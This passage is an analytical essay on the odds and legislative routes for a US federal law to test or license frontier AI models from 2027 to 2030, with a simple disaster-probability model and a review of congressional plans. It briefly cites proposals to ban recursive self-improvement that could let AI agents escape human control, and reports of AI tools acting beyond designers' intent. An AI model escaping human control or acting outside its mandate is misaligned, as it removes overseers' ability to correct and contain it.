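Public pressure also fades within months. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who wanted stricter gun laws rose from 52 percent in October 2021 to 66 percent in June 2022, just after the Uvalde school shooting. By October 2022 it had fallen to 57 percent, losing about two-thirds of the gain.

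Other news can crowd out coverage of a disaster. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters around the world in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007). They found that the American government was less likely to send relief when a disaster competed with an event like the Olympics for television time.

### A simple model

A short formula shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose that AI disasters big enough to change the agenda happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that each has a chance q of leading to the law. Suppose also that Congress might pass the law without a disaster, at a rate of b a year. The chance that the law passes within T years is then

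1 − exp(−(b + λq)T)

Here exp(−x) is the chance that something expected to happen x times on average does not happen at all.

The inputs here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If b is 0, only a disaster can produce the law. Suppose also that λ is 0.5, or one disaster every two years, that T is 2, the length of one Congress, and that q is 0.3. The expected number of laws is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 2, or 0.3. The chance of no law is exp(−0.3), about 74 percent, so the chance of a law is about 26 percent. The table gives the two-year chance for other values.

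| Chance that a disaster yields the law (q) | One disaster every four years | One every two years | One every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 45% | 70% |

Doubling q has the same effect as doubling the number of disasters, and q is the one that supporters of a law can influence. It depends on whether Congress blames the lack of government review, whether a bill passes both chambers before the pressure fades, and whether the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Suppose Congress has a one in two chance of blaming the lack of review, and a bill has a two in three chance of becoming law once it reaches the president. If the sponsors have to write the bill from scratch and have a 30 percent chance of finishing in time, q is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.1. If a complete draft raises that 30 percent to 90 percent, q is 0.3, and the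 two-year chance of a law rises from 10 to 26 percent. A q of 0.6 would require all three chances to be about 84 percent, which seems optimistic for any AI bill.

The accounting scandals of 2002 show how much a finished draft can matter. The energy company Enron had collapsed in December 2001, and the House passed a mild reform bill the next April. The Senate Banking Committee approved a stricter one from Senator Paul Sarbanes on June 18. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted hiding billions of dollars in costs. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0 on July 15, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. The act requires accounting firms to register with a board it created before they can audit public companies, and the board can revoke the registration.

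The model is crude. Disasters may come in clusters, λ will probably rise as companies give AI agents more to do, and a weak law passed after one disaster could lower q for the next. The biggest problem is that q depends on who is president, so it is better to calculate the probability separately for the years before and after January 2029.

### What the new Congress plans

The dates that matter are mostly fixed:

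- On January 3, 2027, the new Congress meets, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and every other unfinished bill will have to introduce them again.
- In 2027 and again in 2028, Congress will write a defense bill, which it usually finishes in December.
- In 2028 Illinois will start requiring outside audits of large AI developers, which will give companies another reason to want one national rule.
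- On November 7, 2028, Americans will elect a president. Trump cannot run again.
- On January 3, 2029, another new Congress meets, and the new president takes office on January 20.

Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers over frontier models before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The odds are poor, as none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

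Lieu is also preparing a broader safety bill and says federal AI rules should work like HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law (Saxena 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). HIPAA's privacy rules set a national minimum and let states be stricter. If that is the part Lieu wants to copy, the bill would preempt much less state law than companies have asked for.

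Democrats plan several AI bills in 2027, covering electricity costs near data centers, independent testing of advanced models, and companies' liability for harm, according to Reuters' *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Chuck Schumer, who will be Senate majority leader, named electricity costs as one of his priorities. Voters notice their electricity bills, so legislation on those costs could easily take the floor time that a frontier safety bill would need.

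Most of these plans would create a testing law rather than a license. A testing law requires a developer to let someone examine its model and perhaps publish the results, while a license also requires the developer to get approval. An aide to Representative Lori Trahan told Reuters that Trahan would push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. That would be a license only if a model that failed could not be sold. Senator Chris Van Hollen's plan calls for mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and for holding developers liable (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*), but it also leaves open whether a model that failed could be sold.

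A few Democrats have gone further. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado would regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to Gioino's *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration must certify the design of a new type of airliner before the manufacturer can sell it in the United States, so taking the comparison literally would mean premarket approval. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency that could police AI companies.

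Van Hollen would also prohibit recursive self-improvement where it could let agents escape human control. Hickenlooper would consider banning it too. A ban is stricter than a license, but if Congress let an agency grant exceptions, the ban would become a licensing system for that research. This may be an easier route to licensing than a bill that covers every frontier model.

Democrats will also be able to issue subpoenas. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has said AI executives should testify under oath. In October Representative Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to report cases in which their AI tools did things the designers had not intended. Such hearings could give supporters an account of the incidents from outside the companies, which they lacked in September 2026.

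The investigations could also make it harder to agree on which agency should license models. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, promising to investigate Nvidia and "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department. Most existing drafts would let Commerce decide which models Americans can use, and Democrats who share that view of Lutnick may refuse to give the department that power. Several Republicans broke with Trump over Nvidia by questioning the government's part in the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, which suggests that some of them will oppose the president on AI and national security.

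### The argument over a special committee

Senate Democrats agreed in late November that they wanted AI rules quickly but were still debating how to get them, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee, a temporary or special panel outside the chamber's permanent committees, to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Hickenlooper proposed one again on November 19 in a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate majority.

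Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers because AI affects the work of every permanent committee in the Senate. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants to model a joint committee on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The Center for American Progress also supports a joint select committee and considers it the best chance for action on the dangers of automated AI research.

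Slotkin's model is an odd choice for people who want strict rules, because the atomic energy committee's members mostly wanted more reactors. An AI committee could be just as friendly to the industry if its members came mainly from states with large AI companies or data centers.

The most important choice in setting up a select committee on AI is whether it could write bills. In June 2002 the House created a nine-member select committee to combine its permanent committees' work on a new Department of Homeland Security. The permanent committees had until mid-July to send in their parts, and the House passed the bill on July 26. The House climate committee that Democrats set up in 2019 had no power to write legislation, and in 2020 it published a report of more than 500 pages. A select committee on AI with a deadline and a bill to assemble could shorten the route to a law, but one that only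 held hearings would give members a reason to wait for its report before acting.

Committee chairs would lose influence to a panel of the first kind. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is preparing to lead the Commerce Committee, would have little reason to hand the subject over. ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reports that Schumer won on December 1. His office had said that he was already working with the incoming chairs on an AI agenda for January. His win therefore favors the permanent committees, although he could still agree to a select committee as a concession.

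Democratic Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran are forming a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. As an informal group, it will have no power over bills, but it could help collect Republican votes.

### Routes to a law

The simplest route is a bill that Trump signs in 2027 or 2028. The Senate's 60-vote rule will be less of an obstacle than before. Senator Hickenlooper wrote in a letter published by his office (2026) that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to end debate, down from 13 in September 2026.

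Trump would be harder to win over, but he might sign a testing law. The White House accord already commits six companies to using outside auditors and leaves room for legislation, and the companies would gain if the same law overrode state rules. He is much less likely to sign a true licensing law, since his June 2026 order expressly disclaimed licensing. He might change his mind if a court ruled that the export controls he used against Anthropic were illegal, because he would then need Congress to restore that power.

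The companies would try to limit any power to stop a model. In October Anthropic was privately pitching a bill that would let the government block a model only if it risked more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures. 24/7 Wall St. thought the bar would make it almost impossible to act before harm occurs, but that depends on the evidence the law requires. If officials had to show only a real possibility of damage on that scale, a model's high scores on tests of its ability to hack or help make biological weapons could be enough.

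Congress could also override a veto, with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, 11 Republican senators would have to vote against their own president. Republicans have done this to Trump once. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. They were defending a bill that pays for the military, and few would take the same risk for an AI license alone.

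Sponsors should therefore look at the defense bill, which Trump would find harder to veto and Congress would find easier to pass over his veto. Attaching a measure to a major bill is difficult but can work. Supporters of the law on reporting cyberattacks failed to get it into the defense bill at the end of 2021 but attached it to a large spending bill three months later. A testing program at the Energy Department would suit this approach because it could fit into a few pages and has an obvious connection to defense. A full licensing system would be harder to include because it would need fees, appeals, deadlines and a new office, and the leaders who negotiate the defense bill usually drop anything that could delay it.

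A budget bill would need only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. A rule on who may release an AI model would very probably fail that test. Trump would also have to sign the bill.

A bill passed late in 2028 could fail because of timing. If Congress adjourns for good before the president's 10 days to consider the bill are up, he can block it by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him. Sponsors who expect a veto would have to get the bill to him by about the beginning of December.

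A new president in January 2029, whether a Democrat or a Republican with Senator Josh Hawley's views, could remove the largest obstacle to a license. New presidents get most done in their first year, so 2029 is the best scheduled opportunity to pass a true licensing law, provided someone has written a complete bill by then. If the president signed it on October 1, 2029, and the agency had 18 months to write its rules, companies would first need licenses in April 2031.

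A catastrophe could make any of these routes faster, mainly by changing what the president wants. President Bush resisted a Department of Homeland Security for months after September 11, 2001, then proposed one himself in June 2002 and signed the law that November. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, but after a disaster he would be under heavy pressure to show he was in charge. He might endorse licensing. He could also impose more export controls, which would not need a vote in Congress and could reduce the pressure on it to act.

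### Forecasts

Published forecasts are mostly vague. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate" and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition. He did not give a number or say how strict the law would be. According to the same article, any legislation would face steep odds while Trump is president. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

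Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance and a former Walmart executive, told Newsweek that AI companies should expect some congressional action on safety, possibly including requirements for independent testing and reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects an "intense time for AI legislation" in the next few months. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, doubts that Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it", because technology companies pay for campaigns and help write the rules.

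Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, according to Klaassen and colleagues. Some investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, but others worried that the industry's spending would not pay off, so the fall is weak evidence about legislation.

The model can turn these views into rough numbers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is already a draft testing law, so a q of 0.3 is reasonable. Trump might sign a testing law without a disaster, so b could be 0.1. Assuming one disaster every two years, the chance of a testing law by January 2029 is about 39 percent. Nobody has published a complete licensing bill, so q for a true licensing law is closer to 0.1. With b at 0, the chance of a licensing law by the same date is about 10 percent.

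If sponsors finish a licensing bill before the next president takes office, q for a license could rise to 0.3 in 2029 and 2030. The chance of a licensing law passing from 2027 through 2030 would then be about 33 percent. With one disaster every four years instead of every two, it would be 18 percent.
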